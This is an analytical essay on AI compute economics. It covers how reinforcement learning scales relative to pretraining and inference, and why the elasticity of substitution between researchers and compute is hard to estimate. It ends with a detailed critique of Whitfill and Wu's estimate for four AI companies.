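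For a fixed model, dataset and recipe, performance from RL approaches a ceiling that more compute cannot raise. Better methods can raise it. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other changes, such as reordering the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models to compare RL compute with inference compute. The charts released with o1, the first of these models, showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with the logarithm of each. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that slope, RL compute would have to rise 10,000-fold to match the effect of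 a hundredfold increase in inference compute. The training curves of o1 and its successor o3 fit the same pattern, as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord combined this result with older estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold has the same effect as increasing training compute 100-fold. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would therefore take about a million-fold increase in RL compute. This estimate is much weaker than the first because it combines results from different models and tasks, including Hex.

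RL nonetheless improved models with little extra compute at first, because developers started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. Once RL matches pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The early gains from RL are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it will need to replace pretraining from now on.

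Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on poorly labelled charts, and that better algorithms can change the slopes. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though these experiments were at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. RL also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference had made possible.

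The reply also points out that the inference cost of a given capability is falling rapidly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to match that score, at roughly a third of the cost. So inference can become a cheaper replacement for pretraining, but some of the saving comes from better-trained models.

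RL performance may not follow one predictable curve in every setting. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best achievable performance in Craftax, a game environment, did not follow a single log-linear trend throughout training. It argues against scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments, so extrapolating a trend from competition mathematics to other work is risky.

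### Whether post-training needs a strong base model

If post-training works better on stronger base models, developers cannot simply stop improving pretraining and rely on post-training instead. Shen, Li and colleagues tested whether it does in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) by varying both pretraining and RL compute. They used chess because the same experiments with large language models would have been too expensive. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move was right. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining.

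Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with an absolute rank correlation between loss and score of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster as RL compute grew. The pattern held across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Shen and colleagues then used their fitted law to find the best split of a compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share rose from about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL early from a weak model was not worthwhile, but once the base model was good enough, a growing share of extra compute was better used for RL.

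These shares are for the score on a single attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining still helped. RL often made a model choose more reliably among moves it already considered likely. On hard puzzles it also made correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before more likely, but it reinforced wrong moves as well. RL is therefore a better replacement for pretraining when the aim is a reliable first answer than when it is to solve a wider range of problems.

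Results from larger models are further evidence that the gains from post-training and inference compute depend on the base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and that some methods start to work only in large enough models.

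The results for inference are more mixed. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it improved about five times as much per extra token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model improved more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, perhaps because it had less room to improve on easy ones.

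Some post-training methods, such as distillation, favour weaker models. A strong pretrained base is also not always necessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games from self-play alone. Shen and colleagues consider that approach impractical for language models at present because rewards would be too rare at the start of training.

Better RL results on stronger base models do not by themselves show that pretraining and RL are gross complements, because more of one input also raises the marginal product of the other in a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1. The law found by Shen and colleagues points to a σ below 1. For a fixed model size, it adds a term for pretraining quality to a slope multiplied by the logarithm of RL compute, and the slope rises with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This makes σ less than 1 unless the pretraining-quality term accelerates strongly enough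 as pretraining grows. However, the law is a local fit to chess puzzles, and Shen and colleagues did not calculate σ.

### The missing compute figures

No one has published an estimate of σ for pretraining and post-training compute in leading models. Estimating it would require both quantities for many models, and they would have to vary independently enough to show how performance changes when one falls and the other rises. Companies rarely publish even the quantities, though DeepSeek is a partial exception. RL for its R1-Zero model took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI left absolute compute figures off its charts for o1.

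Epoch AI concluded that public data on post-training compute are too sparse to establish even a reliable growth trend. It lists only one figure for yearly progress in post-training efficiency, a threefold gain, which Anthropic estimated informally without explaining its reasoning.

A total for post-training compute would not be enough either. The same amount of RL compute can go to a larger model, more attempts per problem, longer attempts or more rounds of updating. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats these choices as a single allocation problem, which also includes judging the answers. Post-training also uses human examples and training environments. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference. Without figures like these, outsiders cannot tell how much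 of a model's improvement after post-training came from compute and how much from better data or methods.

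## Why substitution is hard to estimate from historical data

Even if AI companies published everything they spent on research, nobody could determine σ from the figures alone, because the same history can fit one production function in which researchers and compute are strong complements and another in which they are good substitutes. Economists had the same problem when they tried to estimate σ for capital and labour, and most of what they learned applies to AI research.

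### Three ways to estimate σ

One way to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, is to regress the ratio of inputs on their relative price. If companies minimise their costs, σ can be inferred from how their input mix responds to prices. This method doesn't require measuring research output, which has no natural unit.

Another approach is to fit a production function directly to output and see which σ predicts output best. Researchers then don't need price data or the assumption that companies minimise costs, but they do need to measure output.

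The third way is to vary the inputs by experiment while holding methods fixed. Machine-learning researchers do this when they train many models with different sizes and amounts of data. For AI research, an experimenter would give similar teams different amounts of compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, but for now most estimates have to come from historical data.

### From the CES formula to a price regression

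Let K be research compute, L research labour, r the price of compute and w the wage. Technical change can make either input more productive, so economists multiply each input in the CES formula by its own productivity:

F = [γ(A_K × K)^ρ + (1 − γ)(A_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Doubling A_L has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Better coding tools might raise A_L, and software that fits more experiments onto the same chips would raise A_K. The ratio of marginal products is now:

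F_L/F_K = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (A_L/A_K)^ρ × (K/L)^(1/σ)

A cost-minimising company sets this equal to w/r. Taking logarithms and solving for K/L gives the equation to estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A_K/A_L)

The first term is a constant. If the last term is also constant, a regression of ln(K/L) on ln(w/r) has a slope of σ. Economists then call technical change neutral, because it favours neither input. If A_K/A_L, which nobody observes, changes along with relative prices, the regression attributes part of its effect to prices and the slope no longer equals σ.

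*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) gives the same equation for capital and labour, and notes that it assumes constant returns to scale and competitive markets. Those assumptions are doubtful for AI. When chips are in short supply, for example, a company may value another chip at more than its listed price.

### One history, many elasticities

Suppose wages rise 40% a year relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher doubles every year. If technical change is neutral, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln 2/ln 1.4, or about 2.06, so researchers and compute are substitutes.

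Suppose instead that the true σ is 0.5. The price change alone would raise compute per researcher by only 18%, since 1.4^0.5 is 1.18. The last term accounts for the rest if A_L/A_K grows about 2.9-fold a year. When inputs are complements, more productive researchers need more compute, so the company buys more compute per researcher even though the price change has little effect on its decision.

Other values of σ fit equally well. The ceiling in the table is the largest factor by which unlimited labour could multiply output if compute were fixed and the two inputs had equal weights.

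| Assumed σ | Yearly multiple of A_L/A_K that fits the data | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | none | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | no limit |
| 2.06 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 3 | 1.2 | no limit |

The data rule out only σ = 1. If σ were 1, the ratio of spending on researchers to spending on compute would stay constant, but in the example it falls by 30% a year.

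A_L/A_K rises when researchers become more productive, but also when a unit of compute becomes less useful. A 2.9-fold yearly gain compounds to about 36,000-fold in a decade, which seems absurd as an improvement in researchers alone. If every worthwhile experiment had to be as large as the latest models, and those grew fivefold a year, A_K would fall by 80% a year. On these figures, that fall alone would imply a σ of about 0.7.

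Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a single economy's complete record of output, inputs and prices can be fitted by a production function with any elasticity of substitution at the observed points, unless the economist assumes something about technical change. Each year of data adds two facts, the level of output and the response of the input mix to prices, but also two unknowns, the productivity terms A_K and A_L, so the data cannot determine the elasticity, σ.

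### Assumptions that pin down σ

The simplest assumption is that technical change is neutral. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) notes that many studies of σ rely on it. How far it distorts the estimate depends on the data. In the American economy, capital's and labour's shares of income have been fairly stable, so capital per worker and relative wages have grown at similar rates, and a neutral model gives a σ close to 1 whatever its true value. In the AI example, the same assumption gives 2.06.

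Many growth models assume that only labour becomes more productive. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, used theory and simulated data to work out the error in estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, when both capital and labour improve. Assuming neutrality, meaning that both improve at the same rate, pushed the estimate towards 1. Assuming that only labour improved usually made it too high when the true σ was below 1 and too low when it was above 1.

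A weaker assumption lets A_K and A_L grow at different rates but requires each to follow a smooth path, such as constant growth. Economists can then identify σ from departures from the trend. If relative wages jump one year and the input mix responds, they attribute the response to prices, because the assumption rules out a jump in productivity.

Economists often combine smooth growth with joint estimation and normalisation. Joint estimation fits the production function and the price conditions together, using a single σ. Normalisation measures every quantity relative to a base point, such as its sample average, which gives the weight γ a fixed meaning as one input's share of spending at that point. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) found in simulations that joint estimation recovered σ better than any single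 equation, especially with normalisation. They concluded that economists can estimate σ and biased technical change together under suitable conditions.

With real data, the estimate of σ can depend on what the model assumes about productivity growth. Stewart's *Normalized CES Supply Systems* re-estimates a well-known model of the American economy for 1953 to 1998. When the model assumed constant rates of productivity growth, the best fit was at σ = 0.998, with another peak at 0.51. Stewart considers the peak near 1 an artefact, because the formula divides by 1 − σ and behaves erratically when σ is close to 1. When growth rates could slow over time, the best fit was 0.55, close to the original study's 0.56.

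Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, then applied the method to Canada for 1961 to 2012, using what they considered better data. Elasticities of 0.92, 1.03, 1.18 and 2.2 fitted almost equally well. The best fit was 2.2, but it moved to 1.03 when they fixed one other parameter at almost exactly its estimated value. Even with the extra assumptions, half a century of official statistics were not enough to determine whether capital and labour were complements or substitutes. AI companies have only about a decade of data, and it is much rougher.

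### Fitting output directly

A direct fit has a different weakness, which an approximation by Jan Kmenta from 1967 makes visible. With K/L measured relative to a base point and no technical change:

ln(Y/L) ≈ constant + γ ln(K/L) + [(σ − 1)/(2σ)] × γ(1 − γ) × [ln(K/L)]²

Here Y is output. The elasticity σ appears only in the squared term, so it affects output very little near the base point. With equal weights, 10% more labour raises output by 4.8% if σ = 0.5 and by 4.9% if σ = 2. No measure of research output is precise enough to detect that difference. Doubling labour would raise output by 33% if σ = 0.5 and by 46% if σ = 2, and good data might reveal that difference. But a company's methods also change in the time it takes to change its input mix that much.

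*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) applies a production function to about five decades of AI research. It measures labour by the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts, and compute by the total power of the computers in which American businesses had invested, allowing for depreciation. It compares the model with several measures of output, including papers, patents, chess ratings and an index covering 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

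Douglas and Verstyuk chose a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that σ = 1. They set the output elasticity of compute at 0.20 rather than estimating it from the AI data, because employees' pay makes up about 80% of value added in the American research and development industry. They fitted only a constant for each measure of output. With an elasticity of 0.20, compute that doubles every two years contributes one doubling of output per decade, which is about how fast papers and patents grew. The benchmark measures grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that compute for AI grew faster than their series, which assumes that AI's share of all computing stayed constant.

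The model accounts for 66% to 93% of the variation in the different measures. This fit is not evidence that σ is 1, because a function with another σ and a suitable rate of technical change could follow the same smooth trends. Changes in labour's share of spending would have been more informative, but Douglas and Verstyuk used the share for a single year because the industry's definition had changed over time. They emphasise that labour's output elasticity is 0.8, which means that adding researchers would raise output almost in proportion. However, an output elasticity does not measure how well researchers could replace compute.

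Using sales revenue to measure a company's output introduces another error. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) explains that revenue is output multiplied by price, and that price depends on demand as well as on production. For example, an AI company's revenue could double because customers found new uses for a model that had not improved.

### Inputs that respond to productivity

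The selection problem that Whitfill raised about estimates of algorithmic progress also affects estimates of σ. If a laboratory hires more people and rents more chips to exploit a promising method, a regression of output on inputs attributes the method's effect to the inputs. Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described this problem in 1944, and Douglas and Verstyuk cite it as a reason not to estimate output elasticities by simple regression. The problem also affects price regressions, because a breakthrough can raise both researchers' pay and the compute each of them uses.

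The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the input mix only by changing relative prices. Whitfill and Wu tried local wages for skilled workers. But good instruments are rare, and Stewart and Li warn that a weak one can do more harm than the original problem. With data on many firms, economists can instead infer each firm's hidden productivity from decisions such as how much it invests.

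### Inputs that trend together

Wages at AI companies have risen, compute has become cheaper and compute per researcher has grown. Any two series that rise steadily are correlated, whether or not one causes the other. In the worked example, every year looks the same, so ten years of data contain no more information about σ than one year does.

Economists respond by adding a time trend or studying changes from year to year. Either step removes the shared growth but may leave little except measurement error. They also test whether a fitted model's errors keep returning to zero or drift away from it, because drifting errors suggest a spurious relationship. In the Canadian study, the errors passed this test at all four values of σ, so the test could not help choose among those values.

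### Unmeasured quality

If AI companies pay more because they hire better people, part of the rise in wages is a rise in quality. Let q be the average quality of researchers. The true quantity of labour is then q × L and its true price is w/q. Putting these into the price regression with neutral technical change gives:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln q

If researcher quality rises along with relative wages, the estimated σ is closer to 1 than the true σ, whether the true σ is above or below 1. In the worked example, suppose that better researchers account for half of the yearly rise in relative wages, measured in logarithms. The regression still gives 2.06, but the true σ is 3.1.

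Economists can correct for changes in the quality of inputs. For labour, Stewart and Li used a Statistics Canada series that adjusts for changes in the workforce. For capital, they preferred the unadjusted series because the quality-adjusted one rose steadily relative to output. The choice of adjustment can therefore change the trends from which economists estimate σ. Compute is easier to adjust than labour because researchers can count operations instead of chips, but there is no comparable unit for the skill of a leading AI researcher.

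### Few firms

Only a handful of companies train leading models, and each company's figures closely resemble those from the year before, so ten years of data from one company provide far less information than ten independent observations. Economists normally allow for this by grouping the data by company when they calculate margins of error, but that method works well only with many groups. With four or five companies, the published margins are likely to be too narrow.

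Data from more firms would help most. Without it, researchers can keep the model simple, as Douglas and Verstyuk did, and check whether the estimate stays about the same when they drop a company or a period. A simple model gives a more stable estimate, but it does so by assuming more.

### From plants to whole industries

The elasticity for an industry can differ greatly from that of any firm within it. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that plants using inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0) can add up to an economy with σ = 1. When wages rise, plants that depend heavily on labour lose customers to plants that depend more on capital, so the economy uses less labour even if no plant changes its methods.

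Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, derived a formula for this effect. In its simplest version:

σ_industry = (1 − χ) × σ_plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between plants' products. The index χ (chi) measures how much capital's share of costs varies between plants, from 0 if the share is the same at every plant to 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labour.

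The same logic could apply inside an AI laboratory. Suppose two equally large research projects spend 80% and 20% of their budgets on compute, which makes the index χ 0.36. If σ is 0.5 within each project and ε is 3 between them, σ for the whole laboratory is 1.4. Compute and labour are then substitutes at the level of the laboratory, even though they are complements within each project, because the laboratory can move its budget towards work that needs less compute. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured ε for research projects.

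Oberfield and Raval address this problem by estimating σ for individual plants and then aggregating the results. They used the American census of manufacturing, which covers more than 180,000 plants each time. Because they compared plants at one point in time, they did not have to assume anything about how technology had changed. For 1987, they estimated an average σ of about 0.5 within plants and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The figure for manufacturing rose only from 0.67 in 1972 to 0.73 in 2007. They found higher values in Chile (0.81), Colombia (0.84) and India (1.15), where plants differ more. Baqaee and Farhi's *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (2018) extends the approach to economies in which producers also buy from one another.

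AI research has no such census. A company's own records of its projects might be a substitute, but outsiders cannot see them.

### Values outside the observed range

A regression estimates σ for the input mixes in the data, and the CES formula assumes the same value for all other mixes. Forecasts about automated AI research rely heavily on that assumption. Compute per researcher has mostly risen, but if AI systems supplied vast amounts of research labour on a fixed stock of chips, compute per unit of labour would fall, first to the levels of earlier years and then far below any in the data.

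Economists can use production functions in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, varies with the input mix. *Normalizing VES production functions* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2026) extends normalisation to such functions, which makes them easier to estimate. The fitted functions still describe only the range of input mixes that the data cover. To forecast beyond that range, a forecaster can try several values of σ and see how much the conclusion changes, or run experiments with unusually little compute per researcher.

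### How reliable the capital-labour estimates are

Economists have estimated σ for capital and labour for more than half a century, with far better data than exist for AI, and they still disagree about whether it is above 1. Oberfield and Raval report that a 1976 study of American data found about 1 when it assumed neutral technical change, while later studies that allowed biased change found 0.5 to 0.9. They also cite two prominent studies from 2013 and 2014 that put it at 1.25 and at 1.3 to 1.6, but neither controlled for biased technical change.

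Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.5. The less precise estimates tended to be larger, as would be expected if researchers prefer to report positive, statistically significant results, because a noisy estimate has to be large to be significant.

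The average fell further, to 0.3, when Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to the methods they considered best. Two choices were enough to produce most of this drop. The researchers preferred comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and studies that used the price of capital to studies that used only wages. The 95% interval for the final figure extends to 0.6. They accept that the choice of best methods is subjective, so the correction from 0.9 to 0.5 is more secure than the further drop to 0.3.

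They also found that, across the whole literature, assumptions about technical change had little systematic effect on the estimates. This seems to conflict with the warnings about technical change, but an average over many studies can hide large effects in opposite directions. Stewart's results show how much such an assumption can matter in a single dataset.

None of these values applies directly to researchers and compute, but an error of the same size would greatly change an AI forecast. With equal weights, lowering σ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the ceiling on output from 512 times its starting level to about 1.35 times. Gechert and colleagues could detect the bias because they had thousands of estimates to compare, whereas AI research has only a few.

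## An estimate of substitution between researchers and compute at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for researchers and compute at leading AI companies. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two opposite results from the same data. In one, σ is 2.58, which would make researchers a good replacement for compute. In the other, σ is about zero, which would mean researchers cannot replace compute at all. The result depends on whether a unit of research compute is assumed to stay equally useful as the leading models grow.

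Both estimates come from a price regression, which assumes that companies minimise their costs. They also assume that AI systems did no research work before 2025, so they count all labour in the data as human. A separate constant for each company removes productivity differences that lasted throughout the period.

### Where the data came from

The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods listed for the four companies add up to 25 years. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

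The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and don't separate researchers from product or operations staff. This doesn't bias the estimates if researchers' share of staff stayed constant. If that share fell as the companies built up their product teams, the number of researchers grew more slowly than total headcount, and correcting for this would widen the gap between the two estimates.

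The best wage data come from financial statements, which give total spending on staff. These cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, about half the sample. For the rest, the estimate uses salaries gathered from job postings, news reports and pay websites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, and assumes that salary makes up 40% of total pay.

The price of compute is the hourly rent for a chip divided by the number of operations it can perform in an hour. The researchers matched each company to its cloud provider and to the chips it was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. The exact mix of chips is partly guesswork.

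Training compute is the total for all of a company's models in Epoch AI's database for that year. If a company released no major model that year, the estimate uses the previous year's figure.

They had no series for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. They based this on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable.

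### Raw compute or frontier-sized experiments

In the raw-compute version, research effort is a CES combination of labour, L, and research compute, K. A calculation performed in 2024 is worth as much to researchers as one performed in 2014. With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, the equation is:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

The frontier-experiments version assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the best current models, so experiments need more compute as those models grow. Labour combines with the number of such experiments that a company can run:

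number of experiments = x × K/T

T is training compute, and x is how many times smaller than a full training run an experiment can be and still give results researchers can trust. If K equals T and researchers can trust experiments at a thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 experiments. As long as x is constant, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

An experiment now costs rT/x. Using that price in the regression, and rearranging so that K/L is again on the left, gives:

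ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

In practice, the only difference between the two regressions is that one includes training compute as an extra variable.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, grouping the data by company | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, also allowing for doubtful data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Share of variation explained | 86% | 98% |

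To calculate the larger standard errors, the researchers repeatedly added random noise to each variable, according to how unsure they were of it, and estimated σ again. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the larger errors, the usual 95% intervals run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and from −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. These intervals don't overlap, so random error probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But with only four companies, the intervals may still be too narrow.

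### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive. As a simplified example, suppose that each year wages stay the same, the price of compute falls by 40%, headcount grows by 25% and training compute grows fivefold. Research compute is a fixed third of training compute, so it also grows fivefold.

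| Yearly change | Counted as raw compute | Counted as frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bought | 5× | Unchanged |
| Price of one unit, relative to wages | 0.6× | 3× |
| Total spending on it | 3× | 3× |
| Quantity per employee | 4× | 0.8× |
| σ that fits | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Spending on research compute triples in both columns while the wage bill rises by only 25%, so companies shift their budgets towards compute. In the raw-compute column, compute has become cheaper, and companies would make this shift if compute and researchers were substitutes. In the frontier-experiments column, compute has become more expensive, and they would make the same shift if they could not manage without it.

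Real experiments are probably neither all near the frontier nor all the same size as in 2014, but an assumption between these two does not necessarily give a σ between the two estimates. Suppose researchers get better at learning from small runs, so that a useful experiment needs only 2.2 times more compute each year instead of five times. In the example, each experiment then becomes 34% more expensive relative to wages, yet companies run 79% more experiments per employee. No value of σ fits that behaviour, so something else would have to explain it, such as a change in technology that makes experiments more valuable relative to researchers.

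### Which version to believe

Whitfill and Wu give one argument for each version. The raw-compute version rests on better data because it does not depend on how many frontier experiments companies could run. But if it were correct, training compute would not matter after accounting for prices, so adding it to the regression should have left σ near 2.58. Instead, σ fell to about zero. In an online discussion of the study, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments version for this reason if they had to pick one. But they called the argument "far from airtight", since an extra variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

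The way they measured research compute weakens the argument further. Because K is always T/3, the number of experiments, x × K/T, is always x/3. The data therefore contain no variation in the quantity that the frontier-experiments version is about. Substituting T/3 for K in its equation gives:

ln L = constant + σ ln T − σ ln(w/r)

Research compute drops out, leaving an equation for headcount. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a company's staff was about 0.1% larger when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. A σ near zero could explain this, but so could other factors. For example, a company that expands quickly hires more people and may have to pay more to attract them, which would lower the estimate whatever the true σ. The 98% fit is also less impressive than it looks, because training compute appears on both sides of the original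 regression.

Errors in training compute cause a related problem. They also enter research compute, so they affect both sides of the regression. The training-compute variable then absorbs some of the variation due to prices, which lowers the estimate of σ, possibly below zero. This could happen even if the raw-compute version were correct, so the drop from 2.58 to −0.10 is only weak evidence against that version.

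### How far research compute is from a third

Later evidence suggests that companies spend far more on research compute than on the training runs behind their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used stock-market filings from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, alongside the earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and an estimated tenth or so at OpenAI.

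For OpenAI, that is nearly 30 times the assumed third. The gap in calculations actually performed is probably smaller, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final training runs.

The reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute seems to be based on a broad definition of training. Whitfill and Wu applied it to a much narrower measure, which includes only the models in a public database. According to Epoch AI, the reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research figure spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two categories. Epoch AI assumed that the accounting period was two years, which would double research spending to $2 billion, and then combined the categories.

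A critic in the online discussion pointed out that, by the study's method, OpenAI's research compute would have cost about $30 million, but the company had spent at least $1 billion. The researchers replied that measuring only a constant fraction of research compute would not change σ, because the error would go into the constant term. This is correct, and σ is also unaffected if the fraction varies, as long as the variation is unrelated to relative prices. But relative prices changed steadily over the decade, so any steady change in the fraction would bias the estimate.

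The size of the bias depends on how fast the ratio of research to training compute changed, which nobody has measured. In the simplified example, if research compute had fallen by 20% a year relative to training compute, σ would be 2.3 instead of 2.7 in the raw-compute version and 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the frontier-experiments version. A moderate change in the ratio would therefore affect σ less than the choice of version does. If the ratio had risen quickly, companies would have been running more frontier experiments per employee even as each one became more expensive, and the frontier-experiments version could not fit the data.

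### Spending that does not match productivity

Another critic questioned whether AI companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, as both versions assume. The critic guessed that doubling the number of researchers at Anthropic would raise research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. Those figures imply that the output elasticity of labour is about 2.5 times that of compute, so a company that minimised its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic estimated that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute, about a ninth of the predicted ratio.

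The critic thought a false assumption was more likely than a true σ as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58. For instance, Anthropic may not have bought all its compute at market prices, since some came through a partnership with Amazon, which invested $4 billion in the company. Companies may also have bought chips to earn revenue or to prepare for automated research. Hiring may be limited less by wages than by how many new people a company can train and manage at once.

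The researchers replied that their best figures were for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. That ratio of salaries to compute, 0.7, would reduce the discrepancy to less than fourfold if the guesses about Anthropic's output also held for OpenAI. They accepted that costs may not rise in proportion to the quantity bought, because fast hiring is expensive and large buyers of chips may get discounts. If these effects changed over time, the estimate of σ would be biased. They suggested that including the previous year's headcount might partly correct this.

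A discrepancy that stayed constant over time, even a ninefold one, would not bias σ, because the separate constant for each company would absorb it. The criticism is serious because the likely causes of the discrepancy have changed over time. OpenAI and Anthropic grew especially fast after 2021, and companies had more reason to buy compute to earn revenue once ChatGPT's success made it clear that AI products could sell.

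The researchers also agreed that σ may change. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, AI progress might accelerate and then slow down as compute became scarce. A regression that assumes one σ for the whole decade could not detect this change.

### The robustness checks

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives σ for each version, with the larger standard error in brackets where the paper reports one.

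| Check | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards only, 16 observations | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024, 23 observations | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31, clustered only) | 0.13 (0.38, clustered only) |

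They left out 2024 because AI tools may have begun to help with research that year. They tested DeepMind alone because its wage data are the most reliable. The local-wage instrument passes the usual test of strength in the raw-compute version but narrowly fails it in the frontier-experiments version.

The paper describes the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is fair for the frontier-experiments version, where σ stays near or below zero. But all of those checks use the same fixed third, so they cannot show whether it produces the result.

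The raw-compute version is less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards, σ is less than one standard error above 1, which is too close to tell whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. With the different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which would make them mild complements.

The value of 0.89 matches a calculation the researchers posted in the online discussion after a reader pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as they assumed, the amount of useful research the same chips can do multiplies by about 2.8 each year, so the effective price of compute falls much faster than the rental price.

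The calculation seems to adjust the price of compute but not its quantity. If each operation accomplishes more, effective compute per employee is also higher than the raw figures. In the simplified example, adjusting the price alone gives a σ of 0.89, while adjusting both gives about 1.6. The check is therefore poor evidence that researchers and compute are complements, though it suggests that 2.58 is too high if better algorithms make experiments cheaper.

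### What the estimates can support

The study's result depends most on how large useful experiments must be. The companies' spending suggests that researchers cannot replace compute if useful experiments must grow as fast as the leading models, but that they can if useful experiments stay the same size or shrink as algorithms improve. The data do not show which is true, so neither 2.58 nor −0.10 is a reliable estimate of σ.

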